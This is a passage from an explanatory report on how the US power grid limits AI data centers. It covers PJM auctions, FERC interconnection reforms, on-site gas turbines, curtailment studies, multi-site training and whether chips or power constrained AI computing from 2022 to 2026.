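A higher price might still have led to few new plants in this auction. PJM held it only 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or so. Hardly anyone can plan, connect and build a large power plant in 23 months, so most of the extra money would have gone to owners of existing plants. Stu Bressler, PJM's chief operating officer, gave this as the reason for having a price ceiling, according to Power Magazine.

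The auction sets the capacity price for only one year, so investors in a new plant have to guess later prices. At $325 a day, a megawatt of dependable capacity earns $118,625 a year. Moses Sutton, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, estimates that a new gas plant costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, or $3 million per megawatt. Capacity payments alone would take about 25 years to cover that, before interest, though the plant would also earn money by selling electricity. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for new plants to get 15 years of price certainty.

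PJM responded by planning a one-time purchase of new capacity outside the auction, with terms of up to 15 years and an average cost of at most $555 per megawatt per day. Sutton doubted that this alone would get new gas plants built. Over 15 years, $555 a day comes to about $3.04 million per megawatt, which barely repays the construction cost and leaves nothing for interest.

Works in Progress makes a strong case that the connection queue is a large part of the problem. Many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in PJM's queue for five years or more, and if 30 percent of them had been running, the 2025 auction would have cost 63 percent less. But not all the plants that have got through the queue are being built. By August 2026, projects totaling 51 GW had signed agreements with PJM, and PJM acknowledged that state permitting and supply problems had stalled or slowed many of them.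 Gas turbines, for example, have a long waiting list. A faster queue would have helped more in 2021 than it does now, because a developer who gets an agreement promptly may now have to wait for equipment.

A shortage of power plants doesn't delay a data center's connection the way an overloaded line does. PJM's market monitor, an independent watchdog, filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM has the authority to reject large loads. FERC denied the complaint and said it was dealing with the issues in other cases, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. The data center in the example could therefore get its third line and connect, leaving the whole region with smaller power reserves.

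### What Washington has changed

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard national rules for connecting large loads. His proposal would have covered loads above 20 MW. According to the law firm White & Case, applicants would have paid deposits and the full cost of the upgrades they needed, and operators could have studied loads and power plants together. Joint studies make engineering sense because a 500 MW plant can supply a 500 MW data center beside it without using the distant lines that either would have overloaded alone.

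FERC's authority over data center connections was uncertain because it regulates interstate transmission, while the states regulate retail electricity service, and connecting a data center involves both. On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority instead of a single rule. It found that their rules appeared unjust and unreasonable. PJM's, for instance, contained no study procedures specific to large loads. Each operator had to defend its rules or propose better ones. FERC suggested 50 MW as the threshold for large loads and did not change existing agreements.

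*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) described FERC's separate orders to grid operators as less than the Trump administration had wanted. The practical argument for separate orders is that they put the burden on each operator and limit the exposure to litigation, according to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). When FERC used a national rule to reform the queue for power plants in 2023, a round of compliance filings and lawsuits followed. Under separate orders, however, a developer still faces different rules in each region.

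In August, PJM asked for permission to cut power first to new large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC, the federal regulator, rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

All six operators filed their new proposals between November 13 and 19. PJM wants to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland (2026), *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*), which Gayed says is about twice as fast as its present process. MISO proposed a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and would make customers pay for their upgrades even if they never build. In October, it had proposed a 120-day joint study for loads above 200 MW that come with new generation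 in the same zone (Howland (2026), *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). SPP would limit the upgrade costs it spreads across its region to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, so the limit for a 500 MW data center would be $25 million.

SPP is the furthest along. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes SPP's process for large loads, which FERC approved in January 2026 and which aims for a decision within 90 days. Applicants must pay a $10,000 nonrefundable fee and deposits of up to $300,000 for the main studies. FERC expected the deposits to discourage speculative requests. They may put off someone with land but no customer, but they can hardly matter to a serious developer. OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over $40 billion. At the same rate, a 500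 MW site would cost about $17 billion, and its owner could afford to apply in a dozen places. Having to pay for unused upgrades is a much stronger deterrent.

Texas, by contrast, has softened its proposed rules for connecting data centers to ERCOT's grid, which lies largely outside FERC's authority. In September, the state's utility commission dropped a nonrefundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

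In early December 2026, FERC had not yet decided on the November proposals. On its usual 60-day timetable, it would do so in January. Gayed is about half right that the long wait for power is "not an engineering problem" but a matter of badly written rules. Better rules can cut a two-year study to one year and remove applicants who were never going to build, but they can't shorten the time it takes to make a transformer. If PJM's one-year study began early in 2027, the 500 MW customer would have its results in 2028. If lead times were the same as in 2025, a transformer ordered then could arrive as late as 2032.

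## How companies get power without waiting for the grid

A developer who won't wait until 2032 for a transformer can build a power plant beside the data center, agree to use less power when the grid is short of it, or spread the computing across several sites with spare power. These options usually cost more than an ordinary grid connection or are less useful to the owner. Developers still use them because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center and a year's delay is very expensive.

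### What a year's delay costs

Consider a site that draws 1 GW around the clock. It uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, and its electricity bill depends on the price:

8.76 million MWh × $60 = $526 million a year

8.76 million MWh × $120 = $1,051 million a year

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives October 2025 prices for the rest of the costs. Builders were charging about $12 million per megawatt of computing equipment for a finished data center, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs cost about $3 million. A 10 GW project would need $90 billion for buildings and $150 billion for racks, so a 1 GW site would need about $9 billion for buildings and $15 billion for racks. This estimate is low, since OpenAI's Abilene campus costs considerably more per gigawatt.

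If the racks last five years and the building fifteen, they cost the owner $3 billion and $0.6 billion a year, respectively, before interest and staff. Electricity at $60 adds $0.5 billion, or 13 percent of the total. At $120 it adds $1.05 billion, or 23 percent. Doubling the price of electricity therefore raises the total yearly cost by only about 13 percent.

The cost of opening late depends on what customers would have paid. A site that breaks even at the lower electricity price takes in about $4.1 billion a year. If it opens a year late with its chips already in the building, it loses that revenue but saves $0.5 billion in electricity. The delay therefore costs $3.6 billion, enough to cover the difference between cheap and expensive power for almost seven years. If customers would have rented all 367,000 GPUs for $3 an hour, the lost revenue would be $9.6 billion.

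Temporary power can be worth far more than $120 per MWh. If the owner needs it for only one year, until the grid connection arrives, running the site is better than leaving it idle as long as the power costs less than about $470 per MWh.

The sums are less dramatic for a developer that hasn't bought its chips yet, because it can postpone the order and may get better chips for the same money. It still loses a year of sales to competitors, though. The sums also assume that customers will pay enough for the computing to cover its cost, but they support Ostrovsky's view that operators willing to pay for chips can probably pay for power too. However, those operators can't always get a power plant in time, even if they have the money.

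### Gas turbines at the data center

The best-known case is Colossus in Memphis, where xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. The company could move that fast because it rented existing mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a factory to build new ones.

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, and xAI's reportedly lacked pollution controls. In 2025 University of Tennessee researchers analyzed the air near the site for *TIME* magazine. Ostrovsky recounts that they found nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby neighborhoods had spiked after the turbines arrived. The district has other industrial sources, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from xAI. The local health department had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit in its first year. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization,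 gave notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act, and the following month the department issued a permit for 15 turbines. xAI thus gained some of its speed by installing the turbines before the usual debate about their pollution.

Developers who order new equipment wait longer. In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) set out a schedule for a site that starts without the grid and connects later. For the first stage, they recommend aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines, and similar small industrial models. These produce roughly 30 to 60 MW each and take 18 to 24 months to arrive. Once on site, the smallest can be ready in a day. Developers can combine turbines with gas engines, which work like very large car engines and produce 5 to 18 MW each. Ghosh and colleagues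 suggest, for example, six turbines and 20 engines, for a total of 340 MW.

The first buildings can open after about 24 months, running entirely on gas and batteries. By month 36 the developer has installed the large transformer and high-voltage breaker needed for the grid connection, which arrives between months 48 and 60. The developer then removes some of the turbines and keeps the rest as backup. Starting on gas and batteries saves time because small generators can feed the buildings directly at 13,200 volts, without a large transformer.

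A 1 GW site would need three of these 340 MW sets, or 18 turbines and 60 engines, with almost nothing in reserve. A site without a grid connection also has to own spare generators, because it can't draw on a utility's other plants when one breaks. The spares raise its costs and use up more of the scarce turbines.

AI training is also hard for a small power plant to supply. Thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use can fall and rise within milliseconds. A network fault can leave them idle for several seconds. On a large grid, other customers' demand would partly smooth out these changes, but a gas turbine can't follow them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore add lithium-ion batteries, which respond in about a tenth of a second and take 9 to 15 months to arrive. Operators can also program the GPUs to keep drawing a minimum amount of power during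 pauses, though this wastes some electricity.

### From one queue to another

On-site gas plants shift part of the shortage from grid connections to turbine manufacturing. In July 2026, GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The total includes both firm orders and reservations for places in the production schedule. In late 2025, the company had expected to end the year with about 70 GW.

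Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of turbines in one quarter and signed contracts for another 20 GW. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW, and Mitsubishi had 35 GW of its large models on order. The three companies' backlogs total 220 GW. Not all of this capacity is for data centers or for the United States, and GE Vernova's customers that quarter included Brazil and Qatar. But a data center developer has to compete with all these buyers for production slots at the same factories.

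GE Vernova was aiming to make 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its July backlog would take almost six years to clear. In late 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification for expanding further, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. His caution makes sense, because a factory built for a boom loses money when orders dry up, and nobody knows how long this boom will last.

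Demand was still high in the autumn. GE Vernova's order book for all its products reached $197 billion, 96 percent more than a year earlier (ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026). However, Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests that new turbine orders slowed somewhat.

Data centers buy small turbines mainly because the wait is much shorter than for large ones. Strazik expected buyers in a hurry to favor aeroderivative turbines for a while, and large ones to win in the 2030s because their economics are better. An analyst put the price of US gas turbine orders at $2,500 per kilowatt, which Strazik called a practical illustration. At that price, 1 GW costs $2.5 billion, about a tenth of the cost of the data center it would supply.

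Gas generators also need enough fuel delivered to the site. At 40 percent efficiency, 1 GW of gas generation burns about 200 million cubic feet a day, roughly the average use of a million American homes. A site beside a big pipeline with spare capacity may get that much quickly, but other sites need a new line, which requires permits and agreements with landowners. As of October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data center that planned to generate more than 1 GW off the grid, and it cited the need for a large pipeline as one reason this would be hard.

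### Fuel cells, solar and nuclear power

Developers can avoid the wait for gas turbines by using fuel cells. These turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen dioxide. Manufacturers build them in small modules, so a developer can add more as each building opens. In November 2024 the utility American Electric Power arranged to buy up to 1 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy for data centers. The modules still need a gas supply, and their cells have to be replaced after some years.

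Solar panels and batteries need no fuel and are quick to install, but a data center also runs at night. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (Butt, Fatima and Li, 2026) assumes that in Houston solar costs $1.43 million per megawatt and battery storage costs $0.48 million per MWh. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a site drawing 1 GW needs 4 GW of them, which would cost $5.7 billion and cover around 100 square kilometers. Storing 16 hours of supply costs another $7.6 billion. The total is $13.3 billion, more than five times the price of the gas plant, and the site would still lose power in a cloudy week.

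A smaller solar installation can reduce the grid connection a site needs, but not by much. Butt and colleagues modeled a data center with a peak demand of 88 MW. Spending $100 million on solar and batteries reduced the necessary connection by 6 percent when they paired the highest demand with the weakest sun, and by about 10 percent with average sun. Most of the benefit came from the first $10 million. Demand averaged 95 percent of its peak, so there were few short peaks for a battery to cover and few hours of low demand in which to recharge it.

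Nuclear plants suit a constant load better and may matter a great deal to data centers in the 2030s, but they are too slow to help a developer who wants to open in 2028. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner planned to restart by 2028. Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. A restarted plant also normally sends its power through the grid, so it adds to the region's supply but doesn't give a data center elsewhere a connection. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than a decade to build and cost over $30 billion for about 2.2 GW, or at least five times as much per kilowatt as gas. Google has ordered smaller reactors from Kairos Power, with the first due by 2030.

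### Using less power at the right moments

Developers can also get power from existing plants and lines if they agree to do without it when other customers need it most. A temporary cut in a customer's use is called curtailment. A data center can slow its computers, send work to another site or start its own generators, and the effect on the grid is the same.

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues estimated how much new demand the grid could serve on these terms. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover 95 percent of US peak demand. They assumed that each area could again serve its highest summer and winter demand. They then added a constant new load and cut it back whenever the total exceeded the old peak.

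If an area's summer peak was 100 GW and the new data centers draw 10 GW, they run at full power whenever existing demand is 90 GW or less. When existing demand reaches 95 GW, they have to cut their use by 5 GW. Norris and colleagues measured the sacrifice like this:

curtailment rate = energy cut in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

They increased the new load until this rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit. The 22 areas could take 76 GW at a limit of 0.25 percent, 98 GW at 0.5 percent, and 126 GW at 1 percent.

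A rate of 0.25 percent is equivalent to switching everything off for 22 hours a year. In practice the cuts would be smaller and more frequent, affecting about 85 hours a year and lasting 1.7 hours on average. The average cut would be about a quarter of the new load, but in roughly 12 of those hours the cut would exceed half.

If the estimate is even roughly right, flexibility would cost the 1 GW site in the earlier example about $10 million a year, or 0.25 percent of its revenue. That is far less than the billions it would lose by opening a year late.

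However, the 76 GW figure measures generation, and Norris and colleagues state that it leaves out the transmission network and any local overloads. They also left out how fast power plants can change their output. But they did not count the system's reserves above past peaks either, so the true figure could be higher in some areas.

PJM's expected shortfall in 2028 makes those reserves less reassuring. Each data center that connects also leaves less spare capacity for later ones. PJM's share of the 76 GW is 13.3 GW, while the operator expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak by 2030. Even at a curtailment rate of 1 percent, its share rises only to 23.6 GW. Flexibility could let PJM connect the next few years' data centers sooner, but it would still need new power plants for the rest.

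### What happens when the model includes power lines

Three modeling papers from 2026 partly fill the gaps. In *To Defer or To Shift?*, Chen and Zheng (2026) criticize the Duke study for modeling AI workloads coarsely and leaving out the power network. They modeled two test grids, one a simplified version of the western North American system, and let a planner choose which power plants to add. Flexible data centers reduced the cost of building and running the system by 3 to 21 percent, depending on their location and how congested the power lines were. Delaying work by more than three hours added little benefit.

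Chen and Zheng also found that flexibility sometimes increased the amount of generation worth building. If data centers can move work away from a congested line, cheap power plants that were previously hard to reach become useful, and it pays to build more of them. This lowers costs, but it means flexible demand isn't always a substitute for new plants.

*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data center capacity three sites on a fixed network could hold. Without flexibility, they could hold 4,635 MW. Delaying computing work raised this by 21 percent, and moving work between the sites raised it by 5 percent. Doing both raised it by 34 percent, to 6,232 MW, because work could then go to whichever site and hour had spare capacity.

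Wu and colleagues get this result by assuming that 20 percent of the work can wait up to six hours and 40 percent can move to another site. Their scheduler is also given the whole year's demand in advance, which no operator has. The extra data centers fit because the lines run close to their limits for much longer. They leave testing for reliability under uncertain conditions to later work. A grid planner who has to allow for a failed line would probably approve less than 34 percent.

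For a single site in Houston, Butt and colleagues found that delaying 5 percent of the load by an hour reduced the necessary grid connection by 3.3 percent, without any solar panels or batteries. Delaying more work, or delaying it longer, brought the reduction to 4.3 percent at most. The site had to finish all its work and stay under a lower limit in every hour of the year, and its demand was so flat that an hour's delay mostly moved work into another busy hour. In the Duke study, Norris and colleagues arrived at 76 GW by instead letting data centers use their full power for 99 percent of the year and give up some of it during the few hours when the whole region is short of power. A utility that wants to connect data centers sooner should therefore ask for deep but rare cuts instead of a slightly lower limit all year.

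### How far AI work can be paused

Developers can pause training and resume it later because they regularly save the model's state, called a checkpoint. Users don't notice if a training run finishes a few hours late. Inference is harder to postpone, since a person is often waiting for the answer. Ghosh and colleagues put inference demand at 90 to 100 percent of rated capacity during business hours and 45 to 50 percent in the early morning, so it is high on hot afternoons, when the grid is also busy. An operator can send some requests to a data center in another region, if it has spare chips there.

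In a 2025 field test that Chen and Zheng cite, operators cut power use by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand while still meeting the agreed quality of service for AI users. The cut was close to the average in the Duke study and lasted longer than the average event there. But the test used a cluster of 256 GPUs in Phoenix, so it doesn't show that the same cut would work with 100,000 GPUs on one training run. A 25 percent cut would also be too small for the 12 or so hours a year when power use would have to fall by more than half, so the owner would probably need batteries or generators for those hours.

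The bigger obstacle is the money lost when chips sit idle. The break-even site in the earlier example earns about $470 for every MWh it uses, so its owner has no reason to switch off voluntarily until electricity costs more than that. Bitcoin miners cut their power use more readily because their machines are cheap compared with the power they use. Norris and colleagues mention a miner in Texas that earned more in one month from reducing its demand than from mining, at times cutting its use by 95 percent. An AI company needs a different reward, and the obvious one is a grid connection several years earlier.

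Some utilities and grid operators have started to offer faster or larger connections to customers whose demand can be reduced when needed. In March 2022 ERCOT introduced an interim process that could let large customers connect more megawatts if ERCOT could control their demand. The Californian utility PG&E has a pilot called Flex Connect, which gives large customers faster service if they cut back when the local network is constrained. Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in places including Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan. In August 2025 it signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that extended the practice to machine-learning work.

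Colossus also works this way. By October 2025, xAI was using grid electricity there at off-peak times and its own generation at peak times, according to Epoch AI. Its computers could therefore keep running without drawing on the grid when power was short. For a company with expensive chips, running generators is more attractive than pausing the chips, but the generators run on the days when demand is highest, often in hot weather when air quality is already poor.

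### Training one model at many sites

A company that can't find 10 GW in one place may be able to find 500 MW in twenty. This is easy for inference, since each site can answer its own users. Training is harder because all the chips work on the same model. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run to see whether the distance between sites would make it impractical.

The design uses 23 sites next to existing gas power plants, in an area from Illinois to Pennsylvania and Georgia. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of capacity that it seldom uses. A 4,800 km ring of optical fiber connects the sites, which together hold about 3.7 million GPUs. In about 100 days, the GPUs could perform 5 × 10^28 operations, about 100 times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4.

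The sites share the work through data parallelism. Each site has a full copy of the model, processes a different portion of the training text, and calculates how the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should change. The sites then combine their results and update every copy identically before starting on the next portion. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, trained with 1.8 million of these updates, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each.

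The exchange between sites has to be short compared with 4.8 seconds, and its length depends on distance and on the amount of data:

exchange time = signal delay + (data to send ÷ network speed)

Light in a fiber takes about 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km. With 16 bits per parameter, the sites have to send 1.15 million gigabits around the ring. A link carrying 6 million gigabits per second does this in 0.19 seconds, so the whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, including the light's travel time. Even if the GPUs sit idle during each exchange, the run takes less than 5 percent longer. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection, each exchange would take 32 hours.

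The link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that it would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than half a percent of the $90 billion for buildings.

The technical argument is convincing, though one step relies on a long extrapolation. To leave 4.8 seconds between exchanges, the sites have to process 1.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per update without the model learning less from each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek used at most 63 million tokens per update for its V3 model. If the useful limit is much lower than 1.1 billion, the sites would have to exchange results more often and would need a faster network.

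The supply of power is less certain than the network. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare that much capacity, and uses them to illustrate that the region has some available. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of its possible output each year because its owner keeps it for days of peak demand, when the grid would need it. The sites would therefore also have to be able to cut their power use, and a heat wave across the eastern United States could affect many of them at once. When one site slows down, the others have to wait for it or take over its share of the work.

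Companies already split some training runs across buildings or campuses. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes that Google DeepMind has used more than one campus. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft and Google are among the companies connecting gigawatt-scale sites that could share a training run, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

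Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for a 10 GW project's network, though Microsoft's fiber presumably carries much more than training traffic. Even at $10 billion, the network would cost about 4 percent as much as the project's buildings and racks.

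Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large campuses, which are simpler to run and can handle training methods that need more communication. Spreading a training run across sites doesn't add to the electricity supply, but it lets a company use 23 connections of a few hundred megawatts each, which utilities can often approve sooner, instead of one connection that no utility could provide.

### How much had arrived by late 2026

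Companies have announced far more capacity than they are known to have obtained in these ways. On-site plants supplied hundreds of megawatts for the first stages of Colossus and of Meta's Orion data center. OpenAI's Stargate, which includes Abilene, aims to have more than 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, regards its on-site generation as temporary and plans to move to the grid. A total of on-site capacity would therefore include some plants that later become backup.

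Bitcoin miners have used flexible connections for longer than AI companies have. By 2023 ERCOT had registered more than 750 MW of mining load that it could turn down. The larger figures for AI, including the 76 GW, are modeling estimates. Multi-site training has let companies combine data centers they were already building, and it is hard to say how many of those they would have canceled without it.

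Turbine factories' output limits how quickly on-site gas power can grow. The 3 GW that GE Vernova shipped in a quarter went to customers worldwide, presumably mostly utilities. Delays are also likely to remain common. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60 percent of data center projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules.

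Arshad also cites the insurance broker Howden's estimate of how much off-grid power the industry would need. Data centers took about 5 percent of US grid capacity in 2025. To stay at that share through 2030 while growing at their current pace, they would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid. Howden considers this unlikely. Supplying all 110 GW with gas turbines would take GE Vernova's entire output for five and a half years, at a production rate the company was only due to reach in 2026.

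## Chips or power: which has held AI back, 2022 to 2026

A lack of power reduces the world's total AI computing only if delivered chips sit idle, or if buyers without power order so few chips that factories make less than they could. A data center that opens two years late costs its owner a great deal, but if chips are scarce, the ones meant for it can go to another buyer who has power, and the world may have just as much AI computing.

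### The two-input model

The number of chips that run is the smaller of the number delivered and the number that energized power can supply. "Energized" power is what sites can draw now, not what a utility has promised for later. As an invented example, suppose companies own 10 million chips that need 1,750 watts of facility power each, or 17.5 GW in total, but have only 12 GW energized:

12 GW ÷ 1,750 W ≈ 6.9 million chips

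The other 3.1 million, about 31 percent, sit idle. Another gigawatt would start 570,000 of them.

A national total can hide this kind of shortage. Suppose the same companies had 20 GW, more than enough for every chip. One company has 6 million chips and 8 GW, and the other has 4 million chips and 12 GW. The first could run only 4.6 million of its chips, so more power would help it. The second could run all of its chips with 5 GW to spare, so it would benefit from more chips. They could trade, but moving chips or leasing space takes time. The limiting factor can also change from month to month, because a site may get hundreds of megawatts on a single day, long before or after its chips arrive.

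A delay lowers the total differently from a cap. The world's capacity to run AI models for users is growing 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). If every new chip waited three months for power, the chips running today would be those delivered up to three months ago:

idle share = 1 − 3.4^(−3/12) ≈ 26 percent

With a wait of one month, the idle share would be 10 percent. These are large losses, but in both cases running capacity would still grow 3.4-fold a year, though it would lag behind deliveries. If power capped total running capacity, growth would slow and the wait would keep getting longer.

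### Signs of each shortage

Companies don't normally publish how many of their chips are waiting for power, so analysts rely on indirect signs.

Chips in storage are the most direct sign of a power shortage, but they may also be waiting for a building, cooling equipment or technicians. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Patel said some cloud companies take six months to get GPUs working. He also said operators have to unplug about 15 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installing them, and sometimes send them back.

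An empty building without power shows that electricity is short there, but not that any chips are idle, because a developer can build long before anyone buys servers for the building.

Rising rents for chips seem to point to a chip shortage. But customers rent chips that are already plugged in, so a lack of power would raise rents too. It is more useful to look at what owners do with old chips. An owner who was short of power but could easily buy new chips would replace its H100s with more efficient B200s. If it rents out the H100s for another three years instead, new chips are probably harder to get than power. (There is an exception here as well, since an older building may not be able to cool the new racks, which draw 120 to 140 kilowatts each.)

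Long waits for new chips show that the factories are busy, but not that buyers can use everything the factories ship. Buyers who fear a shortage may also order early and order more than they need, as developers do in grid connection queues. Gas turbines and transformers also have long waits, so a long wait for chips doesn't show which shortage is worse.

### 2022 to 2024: too few chips

AI chips were still a small part of the data center industry in 2023. At the end of that year, North America had about 3 GW of AI data center capacity, or 8 percent of its total, according to figures from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI used in an August 2024 forecast. A company that had AI chips could often find powered space for them, but getting the chips was harder.

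Advanced packaging was the main holdup in making AI chips. A leading AI chip contains one or more processors and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to the processors quickly. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the processors and memory, so the manufacturer TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. TSMC calls this process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

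Chips almost certainly limited total AI computing in 2023, and very probably in 2024, although power was already delaying projects in Northern Virginia by 2024. The best figures on packaging begin in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. The evidence for 2023 is thinner, but Patel also puts CoWoS first in the series of bottlenecks, before power and data centers.

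Epoch AI's researchers expected that to change. In August 2024, they estimated the largest training run that chips and power would each allow in 2030. They expected enough chips for about 9 × 10^29 operations. They estimated that a single campus of 1 to 5 GW could power a run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations, and that a network of sites across the United States could power one of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30. They concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

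The forecast left it uncertain whether chips or power would be the tighter limit. Its range for chips, 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 operations, overlaps much of its range for power. The forecast was also about one company's largest training run in 2030, so it can't show that power was holding AI back in 2024 or 2025. The researchers named packaging and memory as the limits at the time.

Their estimate of the power supply now looks too low. They expected AI capacity in the United States to grow about 47 percent a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. That implies 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. By then, the AI chips sold worldwide needed 30 GW, and at least half of them were probably in the United States. Even if a third of the American chips had been idle, the rest would have been drawing about 10 GW. (The gap is somewhat smaller if the original 3 GW left out cooling.)

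In April 2025 Epoch AI still thought that companies building AI supercomputers could probably get enough chips and money but might run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

### 2025: chips that could not be plugged in

By then CSIS had concluded, in a March 2025 paper, that a lack of power was already holding AI back. The paper included no figure for how many chips the largest cloud companies had idle for this reason. CSIS cited xAI's rented gas generators in Memphis as evidence, but those show that a company with enough money could get around the limit.

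CSIS also argued that the country had effectively no spare generating capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centers needed a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. If the Duke study is even roughly right, flexible data centers need less new supply than that, though few AI data centers operated flexibly in early 2025.

The best testimony about idle chips came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. At the end of October 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner interviewed him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and asked whether the industry might have too much computing capacity within two or three years. Nadella replied that the bigger problem was power, and finishing buildings fast enough close to it. Otherwise, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory", as Techzine's *Satya Nadella* quotes him. He said he already had this problem and was short of "warm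 shells" (buildings ready for chips to be plugged in) rather than chips.

A shell here is an empty data center with its power and other infrastructure in place, as Techzine explains. Nadella was therefore complaining about construction as well as electricity. More power from the utility wouldn't have helped at a site with an unfinished building.

He was in a position to know, but he didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long. Microsoft's plans that week suggest that he didn't expect a very long wait. The company intended to increase its AI capacity by 80 percent in the fiscal year that had begun in July, and to nearly double its data center footprint over two years, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, no longer expected supply constraints to ease that year, and said Microsoft would spend more on both GPUs and data center leases.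 Microsoft would have had good reason to buy fewer GPUs if it had expected its stock of unusable chips to keep growing.

In November 2025, *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) described two buildings in Santa Clara, California, that became a popular symbol of the power shortage. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure sought approval for the other in 2021. Each was designed for 48 MW, and the city's utility didn't expect to finish the necessary $450 million upgrade until 2028.

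The buildings are good evidence of a local power shortage but weak evidence about AI. Together they would supply 96 MW of computing equipment, about 0.3 percent of the 30 GW that the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Gittelsohn and Ma point out that the buildings were meant for local cloud customers who need very fast responses, such as high-frequency traders, while AI developers were putting their huge sites in states like Texas and Louisiana. They also mention no chips waiting inside. Digital Realty typically spends 20 to 25 percent of a data center's cost on the shell. At its average US cost of $13.3 million per megawatt, the shell of a 48 MW building would cost roughly $130 million to $160 million, far less than filling the building with GPUs and leaving them off.

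Power and unfinished buildings limited Microsoft in late 2025, and probably other large companies at times during the year. Whether they also limited the world's total AI computing depends on how many more chips factories could have made.

### Why the chip shortage returned

As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, memory became harder to get. Epoch AI found that the four big chip designers' share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose sharply at the start of the year and reached nearly 100% by the second half. This was partly because newer chips carry more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

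On its own, the designers' share exaggerates the shortage. Part of the jump came from US export controls, which had cut off Chinese buyers and left more HBM for everyone else. Manufacturers also make HBM and CoWoS packaging almost exclusively for AI, so AI companies would use most of the supply even without a shortage.

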